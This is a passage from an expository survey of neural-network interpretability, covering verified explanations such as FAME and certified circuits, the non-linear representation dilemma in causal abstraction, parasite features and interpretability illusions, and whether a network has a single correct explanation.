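- For neural networks, the same difference holds if a fixed dataset supplies the probabilities. It also applies to contrastive explanations.
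- If the features are also independent, a fast method can find a global explanation whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest. For a single decision, no fast method can promise any such factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one input.

For networks, calculating the probabilities by counting examples in a fixed dataset gives a guarantee that covers only those examples, not every possible input. A global explanation also doesn't show why a particular applicant was rejected.

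### Larger explanations, but no false guarantees

Researchers explain single decisions of a neural network using verifiers based on abstract interpretation, which calculate bounds on the network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. If the lower bound on the chosen class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the decision is the same throughout the set. The verifier never confirms a false guarantee, but if the bounds are too loose to confirm a true one, the explanation keeps unnecessary features.

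Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate this with a network that has three input features and three hidden neurons. On the input (0, 1, 1), the network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46, so it chooses class 2. To reduce computation, they merge hidden neurons and have the merged network output ranges instead of exact scores. The table gives these ranges when the third feature stays at 1 and the other two vary between 0 and 1.

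| Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Is the third feature enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three hidden neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | Cannot tell |
| Two hidden neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |

The third feature is enough in the original network too. With all the neurons merged, the verifier can confirm only the larger set of the second and third features. Bassan and colleagues therefore start with a heavily merged network and split neurons only when a check fails. On three image datasets, this reduced the computing time by 36% to 56% compared with using the full network throughout. They also tested two popular methods that use random samples instead of a verifier. At most 25% of those methods' explanations guaranteed the decision.

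### FAME

Freeing features one at a time is slow for images with hundreds of pixels, but freeing several at once is risky. On the input (1, 1, 1), we can free $x_1$ or $x_3$ separately, but if we free both, the input can become (0, 1, 0) and the output changes. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, solve this by limiting the combined effect of a group $A$ of free features. For each rival class $i$, their verifier finds numbers such that

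$$f_i(x')-f_c(x')\le b_i+\sum_{j\in A}c_{ij}$$

Here $f_c$ is the score of the chosen class, $f_i$ is the score of rival class $i$, and $x'$ is any input the free features allow. The number $b_i$ is negative if the chosen class starts with a lead, and $c_{ij}$ is the most that freeing feature $j$ can reduce that lead. If the right side is at most 0 for every rival, all the features in the group can be free together.

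FAME can free a group of features together if their total effect stays within a limit for each rival class, set by the chosen class's lead over that rival. Suppose the leads over two rivals are 10 and 20. Freeing feature 1 reduces these leads by up to 2 and 8, feature 2 by up to 7 and 4, and feature 3 by up to 3 and 3. FAME first frees feature 3, which reduces neither lead by more than 30%, and then feature 1. Together they reduce the leads by up to 5 and 11. Adding feature 2 would bring the first total to 12, above the limit of 10, so feature 2 stays fixed. FAME then recalculates the limits for a narrower set of inputs, which often lets it free more features.

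Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, the leading earlier method, which uses an exact verifier. They used two networks that read handwritten digits and two that read traffic signs. In each pair, one was fully connected and the other was convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters across the image. The guarantees cover changes of up to 0.05 in each free pixel for digits and 0.01 for signs. The table shows the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to find it.

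| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks and found smaller explanations on three. It can find a smaller explanation than VeriX+, an exact method, because VeriX+ also stops at a minimal set, which may not be the smallest. But these networks are very small. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons each.

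Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network with five convolutional layers, which classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. A single round of FAME freed only about 5 or 6 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took about 32 minutes. They report that the complete procedure freed an average of 241 pixels over the full set of images. The average explanation therefore still contains 783 of the 1,024 pixels, which is correct but of little use to a person. Some of those pixels may be unnecessary, because the verifier's limits get looser as networks get deeper.

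### Guarantees for circuits

The same standard can apply to a network's components instead of its input features. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that provably reproduce the network's outputs. They keep the circuit $C$, hold every other component at constant values $\alpha$, and require

$$\|f_C(z\mid\bar C=\alpha)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every input } z \text{ in a region}$$

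Here $f_G$ is the full network and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed. To check this, the network and the circuit are joined into one larger network with a shared input, and a verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. A second guarantee covers the choice of $\alpha$ by requiring that the circuit still give nearly the right output for any values the other components could take on inputs in the region.

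Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". In their example, six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1\oplus x_2$, $x_1\oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is 1". The network combines all six with $\oplus$, so the repeated terms cancel and the output is $x_2$.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
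| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | Components 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit is faithful | Component 1 |

The usual search starts with all the components and tries to remove them one by one, keeping any whose removal would make the circuit unfaithful. Here it removes only component 6 and stops at components 1 to 5, because removing any one of them changes the output, even though component 1 alone is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. That condition holds when a circuit has to meet both guarantees, the region for the second includes the region for the first, and the components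 can jointly take any combination of the values they can take separately. Under the same condition, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that overlaps with every "blocking set", a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations are related in the same way, with features in place of components.

They tested the first guarantee on networks for digits, traffic signs, photographs and runway images. Circuits found by an ordinary search using sample inputs met the guarantee over the whole region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The certified circuits always met it, because certification requires it, and were only slightly larger. For digits, the certified circuits had about 16 neurons instead of 13, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of 0.3 seconds. Verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art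 models, so nobody can run this test on a large language model.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead certifies that a limited number of edits to the examples used to find a circuit won't change whether a component is included in it. This protects against circuits that depend on a few unusual examples, but not against circuits that fail on new inputs.

### What a guarantee leaves out

A sufficient reason depends only on the network's output for each input, not on how the network computes it. For example, we can rewrite the earlier rule as "($x_1$ or $x_3$) and ($x_2$ or $x_3$)". This version has different intermediate steps but gives the same output on every input, so it has the same sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. Such explanations can have behavioural faithfulness, but not the explanatory faithfulness that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require.

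Darwiche argues that the steps a classifier takes to reach a decision are irrelevant to explaining it. For this purpose, decision trees, probabilistic models and neural networks are all functions from inputs to classes. This view works well for a rejected applicant who wants to know what would have led to a different decision. It doesn't help an engineer repair the network that classifies any image with three particular white pixels as a 0, because the engineer has to know which computation to change.

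*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) uses a network's internal values to find explanations, but the explanations are still conditions on the input. The method simplifies the search by fixing some hidden neurons as active or inactive, matching their state on the input being explained. This lets it explain deeper networks than earlier logical methods could. Its explanations can also describe relations between features, such as "these two values add up to more than 1".

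Certified circuits go further, because they identify components that are enough to produce the output, but they don't show what those components compute. Finding that out requires proposing a high-level model of the circuit and testing its steps, as in the causal and replacement views.

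## Which mappings between network and explanation should count

Comparing the inside of a network with a high-level model requires a mapping between them, and if too many mappings are allowed, a false explanation can seem correct. The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to program states is allowed, nearly every object runs nearly every program.

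### The rock that runs every program

Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, while a rock warms in the sun. The rock's temperature goes from 20.1 to 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees. If we map 20.1 and 20.3 to A, and 20.2 and 20.4 to B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just like the program. Another mapping would turn the same temperatures into four positions in a game of chess. Whoever writes that mapping has to work out the positions first, so the rock contributes nothing to working them out.

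David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system must do more than pass through the right states once to implement a program. As Geiger, Harding and Icard describe his reply, the system must have parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state, and those parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A chess program stores what is on each square, and changing one square changes what the program does next. Nobody can find a part of the rock that stores the white queen's position, or change the game by altering that part.

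Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise. The test is demanding if each part of the explanation has to correspond to a group of neurons. But researchers also allow translations (reversible changes of variables) before aligning the network with the explanation, and if they allow every translation, the puzzle about the rock returns.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some translation makes any network implement any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

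1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
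5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1 if its numbers have unlimited precision, even though this assumption sounds the least likely because networks often discard information.

The four-input network from the earlier sections doesn't meet it. All its hidden neurons are 0 on both 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1, which is why it could not implement the rival model that compares $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_4$. One extra neuron changes this. Let

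$$h_5=8x_1+4x_2+2x_3+x_4$$

This gives each of the 16 binary inputs its own number from 0 to 15. If no later neuron uses $h_5$, the network's outputs don't change. But we can now construct a translation of the first hidden layer under which the network implements the rival perfectly.

1. Replace the five hidden neurons with five new variables. In an ordinary run, the first two, $u$ and $v$, both equal $h_5$, and the other three are 0. Either $u$ or $v$ alone identifies the whole input.
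2. Use $u$ for the rival's first comparison and $v$ for its second. For example, $u=10$ means that the input was 1, 0, 1, 0, so $x_1$ equals $x_3$.
3. An interchange intervention can leave $u$ and $v$ with values from two different inputs, a combination that no ordinary run produces. There are 240 such combinations. For each one, work out the rival's answer and choose hidden activations that make the network give it. Setting $h_1$ to $h_4$ to 0, 0, 0, 0 gives "same relation", and 1, 0, 0, 0 gives "different relations".
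4. Give $h_5$ a new value for each combination, such as 16, 17 and 18, so that the translation stays reversible.

The rival failed earlier with 0, 0, 0, 0 as the base and 1, 0, 1, 0 as the source. Now the intervention changes $u$ to 10 and leaves $v$ at 0. Both of the rival's comparisons hold, so it predicts "same relation". Our list of combinations converts 10 and 0 into hidden activations that give this answer, and the network outputs 0 as predicted. The rival's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) has risen from chance level to 100%.

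Here the list supplies the rival's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce both outputs. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Each input can be given its own number, so a single variable can always identify the input, and the spare neuron stores a record for later layers to use.

### Aligning networks that have learned nothing

The theorem shows only that a suitable translation exists. Finding one by training might be impossible, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one on the two-pairs task, with lists of four numbers in place of the binary inputs. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99% of the time. They compared three methods: searching for the best neurons without any translation, using rotations, and using a flexible translation that was itself a reversible neural network.

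With rotations, the three-step model fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones. A researcher might infer that the network represents the two comparisons early and then merges them into an answer. With the flexible translation, the model fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the difference behind that inference disappeared. The flexible translation also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

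For one algorithm, however, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of translation. This algorithm copies the first list of numbers into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step. No two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same activations, so the network had not lost the information. When the researchers trained the flexible translation on only 1,000 examples, it got over 99% of them right. The translation model could memorise a small set, but it was probably too small to learn the complicated translation that the full set needed.

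Sutter and colleagues found more striking results in language models. The task was to identify the indirect object in prompts such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The high-level model uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which are publicly available at many stages of training. On untrained models of every size tested, a flexible translation reached 100% IIA.

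This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained language model has no method for finding indirect objects, so the method must have come from training the translation.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss variables that a network stores in a complicated way if they allow only simple translations, but if they allow every translation, a perfect score is no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

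### Allowing only linear translations

The most common response is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. The justification is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network stores each piece of information along a direction in its activation space, or in a subspace spanned by several directions. A weighted sum of activations is then enough to read off a value. The hypothesis is plausible partly because most layers start by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so they can easily use information stored this way.

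There is a good deal of evidence that neural networks store causal variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that used linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and grammar in neural networks, mostly language models. In 2025, they knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly. But the studies all looked for linear structure, so they would probably have missed anything else.

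The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction identifies a symbol and its length gives the symbol's position. Copies of a symbol at different positions therefore lie along the same line, and no rotation can separate them.

Other cases are less clear. One team concluded that a network trained on the board game Othello represents the board non-linearly. Another then found a linear representation by asking whether each piece belonged to the current player, instead of whether it was black or white, so the apparent non-linearity came from looking for the wrong variable. Language models place the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. A circle lies in a plane, so a linear map can still isolate it, but no single direction encodes the day. This counts against the hypothesis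 only if a feature must be one-dimensional.

The experiments on indirect objects offer some indirect support. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, the IIA of linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible translation scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear translations were measuring something the model had learned, but they could not find a formal argument for it. They also note that the linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even these may have learned part of the task.

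### Judging a translation by what it predicts

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem, which fits their view that a network can implement an algorithm that does not explain the network well. Some philosophers would exclude unnatural mappings, but Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that even a contrived mapping provides control, so the exclusion would need some other basis.

They argue that a good explanation is usually good because it tells us about cases we have not seen. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, rather than understand one fixed list of inputs and outputs. The task itself also often has no exact boundary.

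Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. The internal state that recorded that two faces match should now record that two arrows match. If the child fails with arrows, the state represented sameness only for a narrower range of things.

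The two alignments of the small network differ in the same way. We chose the original alignment, which uses $B_1$ and $B_2$, with only 0 and 1 in mind, but it also works for whole numbers from 0 to 199. The rival's list of 240 combinations covers only the 16 binary inputs. To add another input, we would have to add new entries and work out the rival's answers ourselves.

Some evidence from real networks supports this reply. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task. The task might be to say whether a price falls between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. The flexible translations also failed one test of this kind, in which Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and found that its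 IIA was low on another.

The test is harder the more the new cases differ from the old ones. Holding out some prompts at random is not enough, because the 100% IIA on untrained language models was itself measured on held-out prompts. Contrived translations were hard to find only for the algorithm that copies the first list. Ordinary training found them for the other algorithms and for indirect objects, although Geiger, Harding and Icard say they proved strikingly hard to find in practice.

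### Weighing accuracy against complexity

Another reply is to allow every translation but penalize complex ones. The list of 240 combinations is then a poor explanation despite its perfect IIA, because the original alignment also has perfect IIA and needs only a short rule for each variable.

The same issue arose earlier with probes, small models that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers never agreed on one solution, but between 2018 and 2020 they proposed testing whether a probe could also learn arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe and its errors.

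Plotting accuracy against the complexity of the translation shows that training makes the algorithm easier to fit to the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, although the highest score is the same throughout. Before training, a near-perfect score requires a flexible translation with several layers. Later in training, one or two layers are enough, and by the end even a linear translation comes close.

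No theory specifies how much extra accuracy justifies adding a layer to the translation. If a linear translation scores 85% and a two-layer one scores 99%, the gap might reflect a real variable that the network stores non-linearly, or something the translation itself learned. Sutter and colleagues leave the decision to the researcher, who may choose linear translations if there is independent reason to expect linear storage. Fitting the same kind of translation to an untrained copy of the network is a useful control, because only the difference between the two scores can reflect what the network has learned.

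### Interpretability illusions

A linear translation, even a rotation, can also create an effect that the network does not have, although these replies treat linear translations as the safe option.

Suppose we rotate a layer's activations and then swap a single coordinate. If $r$ is that coordinate's direction, with length 1, the new activations are

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+\langle r,\;h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}}\rangle\,r$$

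The term in angle brackets is the difference between the source and the base along $r$. The intervention moves the base by that amount along $r$, so it reads from and writes to the same direction.

Now take two neurons. The first is −1 or 1 depending on some property of the input, but no later neuron uses it. The second is 0 on every input, but the output would change if it were positive. Swapping either neuron alone between two inputs has no effect on the output, but swapping the component along the diagonal $(1,1)$ can change it. With $(-1,0)$ as the base and $(1,0)$ as the source, the difference is $(2,0)$. The swap adds half of this movement to each neuron, so the new activations are $(0,1)$. The second neuron is now positive, so the output changes. This makes it look as if the network uses the property, although it never does in an ordinary run.

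Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this effect in 2024 and called it an interpretability illusion. They argued that such an intervention is unfaithful because it relies on a direction that has no effect on the output.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disagreed. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their answer as saying that a real representation can also lie at an angle to the directions that later layers ignore. Suppose the second neuron in the example also varied with the property, so that ordinary inputs gave $(-1,-1)$ or $(1,1)$. The network would then store the property along the diagonal and use it through the second neuron. Swapping along the diagonal would be the correct intervention, even though half of the movement would still go to a neuron that nothing uses. An intervention that uses an ignored direction is therefore not necessarily misleading.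 Atticus Geiger was an author of both papers.

The two cases differ in what the second neuron does in ordinary runs. In Makelov's case it is dormant, and the intervention produces activations that never occur in those runs. Looking for dormant directions would not detect every illusion, because some misleading interventions don't use one.

### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues begin with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that it continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Some direction in its activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. They then imagine adding a neuron that is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The neuron is connected to nothing, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input.

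A translation can make a model appear to follow an absurd rule, such as that a man takes a singular verb and a woman takes a plural one ("the man is", but "the woman are"). It does this by combining the gender neuron and the direction for verb number into one variable. Swapping this variable from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man then makes the model prefer "are", as the rule predicts. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, which links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Both directions may have a real function elsewhere in the model, unlike the dormant neuron in Makelov's illusion.

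Rotations can find parasites too, but other linear translations do so more easily because they can read from one direction and write to another:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+\langle r,\;h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}}\rangle\,w$$

The only restriction on the writing direction $w$ is that $\langle r,w\rangle=1$. Suppose the first coordinate is the gender neuron and the second is verb number, with −1 for an ordinary singular subject and positive values for plural. "The man" is at $(-1,-1)$ and "the woman" is at $(1,-1)$. A diagonal swap from the woman to the man moves "the man" to $(0,0)$, which isn't plural. If the intervention instead reads gender, with $r=(1,0)$, and writes along $w=(1,1.5)$, it moves "the man" to $(1,2)$, which is clearly plural.

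Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear translation of this kind exists if the two groups of inputs form tight, well-separated clusters along the reading direction. A swap between groups must move the activations far enough to change the output, and a swap within a group must leave them on the same side. The two directions need no causal relation and can even be at right angles. If the translation must be a rotation, the groups have to differ more to begin with, because a rotation cannot amplify the difference.

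#### Agreement

They tested the rule about men and women on real language models with no added neuron. Their translation rotated all the activations and then applied a more general linear map to just two coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1b, it made gender control verb number across many layers, and more strongly than rotations did.

They report the same test on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5b, the intervention multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 17 at the best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both methods multiplied the odds by about 12, so a rotation alone was enough to produce the effect. For comparison, intervening on genuine number agreement in Pythia-1b multiplied the odds by about 74.

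An ordinary check of outputs would reveal this parasite, because without any intervention the rule predicts "are" after "the woman", while the model gives "is" a higher probability. The experiment measured only how much each intervention changed the odds, so this disagreement didn't affect the score.

#### Addition

The high-level model in the addition experiment gets the right answers, so it has no such giveaway. It adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a one, and then adds the tens digits. This algorithm had been proposed in a published benchmark for interpretability methods as one that language models might use.

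Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Computing 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, but 18 + 11 does not. Replacing the carry in the first sum with the absence of a carry from the second should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible translation could, which might look like the discovery of a carry variable that rotations had missed.

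Three further results suggest that it was a parasite.

- The same method could make the carry change the answer by any amount. Sutter and colleagues trained it to add or subtract $n$ instead of 10, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every $n$ from 1 to 9. Nobody thinks that Llama carries a 7.
- Within the two coordinates, the sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the effect on the answer depended on the other. For real number agreement, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.
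- Removing the two coordinates reduced Llama's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average.

The test with other values of $n$ is the most convincing. The small drop in accuracy is weaker evidence because, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one.

#### Parasites that generalise

A third experiment creates a problem for the reply that translations should be judged by how well they generalise. Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The movie was excellent and superb" as positive or negative. The adjectives should determine the answer, but Sutter and colleagues trained a translation to make the topic determine it, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. The translation still multiplied the odds of the target answer by about 37 on nouns and adjectives that had not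 appeared in training.

Testing on new names exposed the flexible translation in the earlier experiment, but testing on new words did not expose this parasite, because the topic direction is real. It separates new words about food from new words about entertainment as well as it separated the old ones. The direction that steers sentiment also keeps working, and only the link between the two directions is false. Predicting the model's ordinary answers would be a better test, because the parasite wrongly predicts a positive verdict for a terrible concert. But even that test fails for addition, since the carry algorithm predicts the right sums.

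The definition of a parasite is also incomplete, because it requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, and Sutter and colleagues don't formally define causal independence. One sign of it they offer is that the directions concern unrelated properties of the data. Another is that moving along one direction doesn't affect how the other steers the output. The first sign is easy to judge for gender and verb number because we know English grammar, but for a network that predicts how proteins fold, nobody may know which properties should be unrelated.

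### Interpreting a high IIA

A high IIA shows that the chosen layer contains enough information to tell the variable's values apart, and that the interventions affect the output as the high-level model predicts. That may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the network, but a high IIA doesn't show that the network uses the variable without intervention. Two kinds of controls help test whether it does.

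The simpler check is to run the same search on cases where it should fail. If the search also finds a translation with high IIA on an untrained network, or for a false hypothesis such as a carry that adds 7, the high score for the real hypothesis is not evidence for it. Low scores on these controls make a high score on the real hypothesis much more informative. Researchers can run these controls whenever they can run the search.

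The other control is to check whether the activations after an intervention also occur on ordinary inputs. With the original alignment of the small network, they do for every swap in the first hidden layer. For example, replacing the first pair's values on the input 1, 1, 0, 0 with those from 1, 0, 0, 0 gives exactly the first layer of a run on 1, 0, 0, 0. None of the 240 combinations in the contrived translation passes this check. The swap from "woman" to "man" also fails, because it leaves the activations on the plural side, where a sentence about one woman never is. The comparison has to be with inputs for which the variable really has the new value, not with just any input, since a parasite can move a sentence about one man to where sentences about several men normally are.

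A low IIA is also ambiguous, because the network may contain the variable in a form that the permitted translations cannot find. In Llama's arithmetic, for example, rotations found no carry variable, and the more flexible translation found one that was probably a parasite. Llama may still compute a carry and store it non-linearly.

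## Whether a network has one correct explanation

Restricting the mappings rules out many contrived explanations of a network, but more than one explanation may remain. If two different explanations of the same behaviour pass every test, the tests cannot show which is correct.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. Suppose a café sells coffee and cake only as a pair, for 7 euros. However many receipts we collect, the coffee could cost 3 euros and the cake 4, or the reverse, so the two prices are not identifiable. One order for coffee alone would determine both. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. Explanations are identifiable under a given standard of validity if only one explanation of a given behaviour meets that standard.

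### When two explanations conflict

Two explanations of a network can both be right when they describe it at different levels. For the four-input network, someone can accept both "It reports whether two pairs show the same relation" and the three-step account with $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C$. According to Méloux and colleagues, explanations conflict when they explain the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. For example, placing $B_1$ in $h_1$ and $h_2$ conflicts with placing it in $h_3$ and $h_4$.

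Some apparent conflicts between explanations come from the choice of inputs. A network may use one mechanism on some inputs and another on the rest, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns that a single faithful circuit can combine both. Two explanations that each describe one mechanism conflict only if both claim to cover all inputs.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

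Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to list and test the possible explanations. They searched in two ways that correspond to how researchers study larger networks.

The circuit-first search tested every part of the network on its own, with everything else deleted, and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. It then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activations. It found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

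The algorithm-first search started with two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate results, requiring an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Both formulas fitted, with 159 possible placements in total. The search used no rotations or other translations, so these results don't depend on the theorem that any network can implement any algorithm if all translations are allowed.

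Another XOR network of the same size shows where so many interpretations come from. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one of its circuits, along with the activation at which each neuron counts as "on". From these thresholds we can work out how the neurons behave:

| Neuron | Both inputs 0 | Inputs differ | Both inputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, both neurons | High | Middle | Low |
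| Second layer, neuron 1 | Middle | Low | High |
| Second layer, neuron 2 | Middle | High | Low |

Each neuron has three levels, but a logic gate has only two values, so the interpreter has to choose a threshold. Neuron 1 in the second layer means "the inputs are equal" if the threshold is 0.151 and "both inputs are 1" if it is 0.397. Neuron 2 can mean either "not both inputs are 1" or "the inputs differ". In one of the 24 interpretations, neuron 1 detects that the inputs are equal and the output negates its value. In another, neuron 2 detects that the inputs differ and the output copies its value. These interpretations conflict because the output depends on a different neuron in each.

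Other interpretations differ only in cases that never arise. Suppose one first-layer neuron, $A$, means "not both inputs are 1" and the other, $B$, means "both inputs are 0". Whenever $A$ is 0, both inputs are 1, so $B$ is also 0. The gates "$A$ is 0" and "$A$ and $B$ are both 0" therefore always agree in this network, and we cannot tell from ordinary runs which one a later neuron computes.

The circuit-first search accepts so many interpretations partly because it never intervenes on the neurons it interprets. The algorithm-first search does intervene, and it left far fewer explanations in this second network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted, with 12 placements between them. Only two of the four are substantially different, since the others just reverse the meaning of some intermediate results. One formula checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other does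 the same and then needlessly repeats the first check. The explanations therefore differ much less than one would expect from the figure of 45,500, but the test still failed to pick a single formula or a single placement.

### Larger networks and harder training

Larger networks had more explanations in experiments by Méloux and colleagues. As the width of each hidden layer increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

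Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each function, but the reduction levelled off after four functions. Adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training for longer made little difference. Méloux and colleagues even found several explanations for untrained networks that computed a logic function by chance.

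They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It was too large to search completely, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can check whether different parts of the model produce the same effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three models with about 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with the ones they had when the model was given a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" (Simba). This usually made the model prefer the answer to the simpler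 question.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed the answer in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. An explanation that attributes the answer to one of these subsets is therefore no better supported than one that attributes it to the other.

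This does not show that the models have two competing mechanisms, because the neurons' effects mostly added up. If Scar leads Simba by 3.5 points and each of the 12 neurons takes one point off that lead, any four can change the answer. The 12 neurons can then be split into three separate groups that each change the answer, even though all 12 may belong to one mechanism. Additive effects would also fit Yavuz's finding that separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, since a smaller lead takes fewer neurons to overturn. That finding is tentative because Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the data.

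Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much a published explanation depends on the analyst's choices. Mahale searched for the circuit that identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 small, using other researchers' settings, such as different ways to remove components and to measure the effect. Of the combinations tried, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a typical pair of these circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

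Mahale's program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

Part of this variation arises because analysts measure success differently, and so use different standards. That part falls outside the question of identifiability, which is whether several explanations can meet one fixed standard. But when Mahale compared only circuits found with the same measure, the statements still differed for 59% of pairs. The circuits were not arbitrary, since among circuits of equal size the statements differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits.

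Researchers can also describe the same model in terms of different parts. Hu and colleagues note that the features learned from a model's activations are not the only way to divide up its activity, so the same uncertainty applies to a circuit built from those features.

### The argument for a unique explanation

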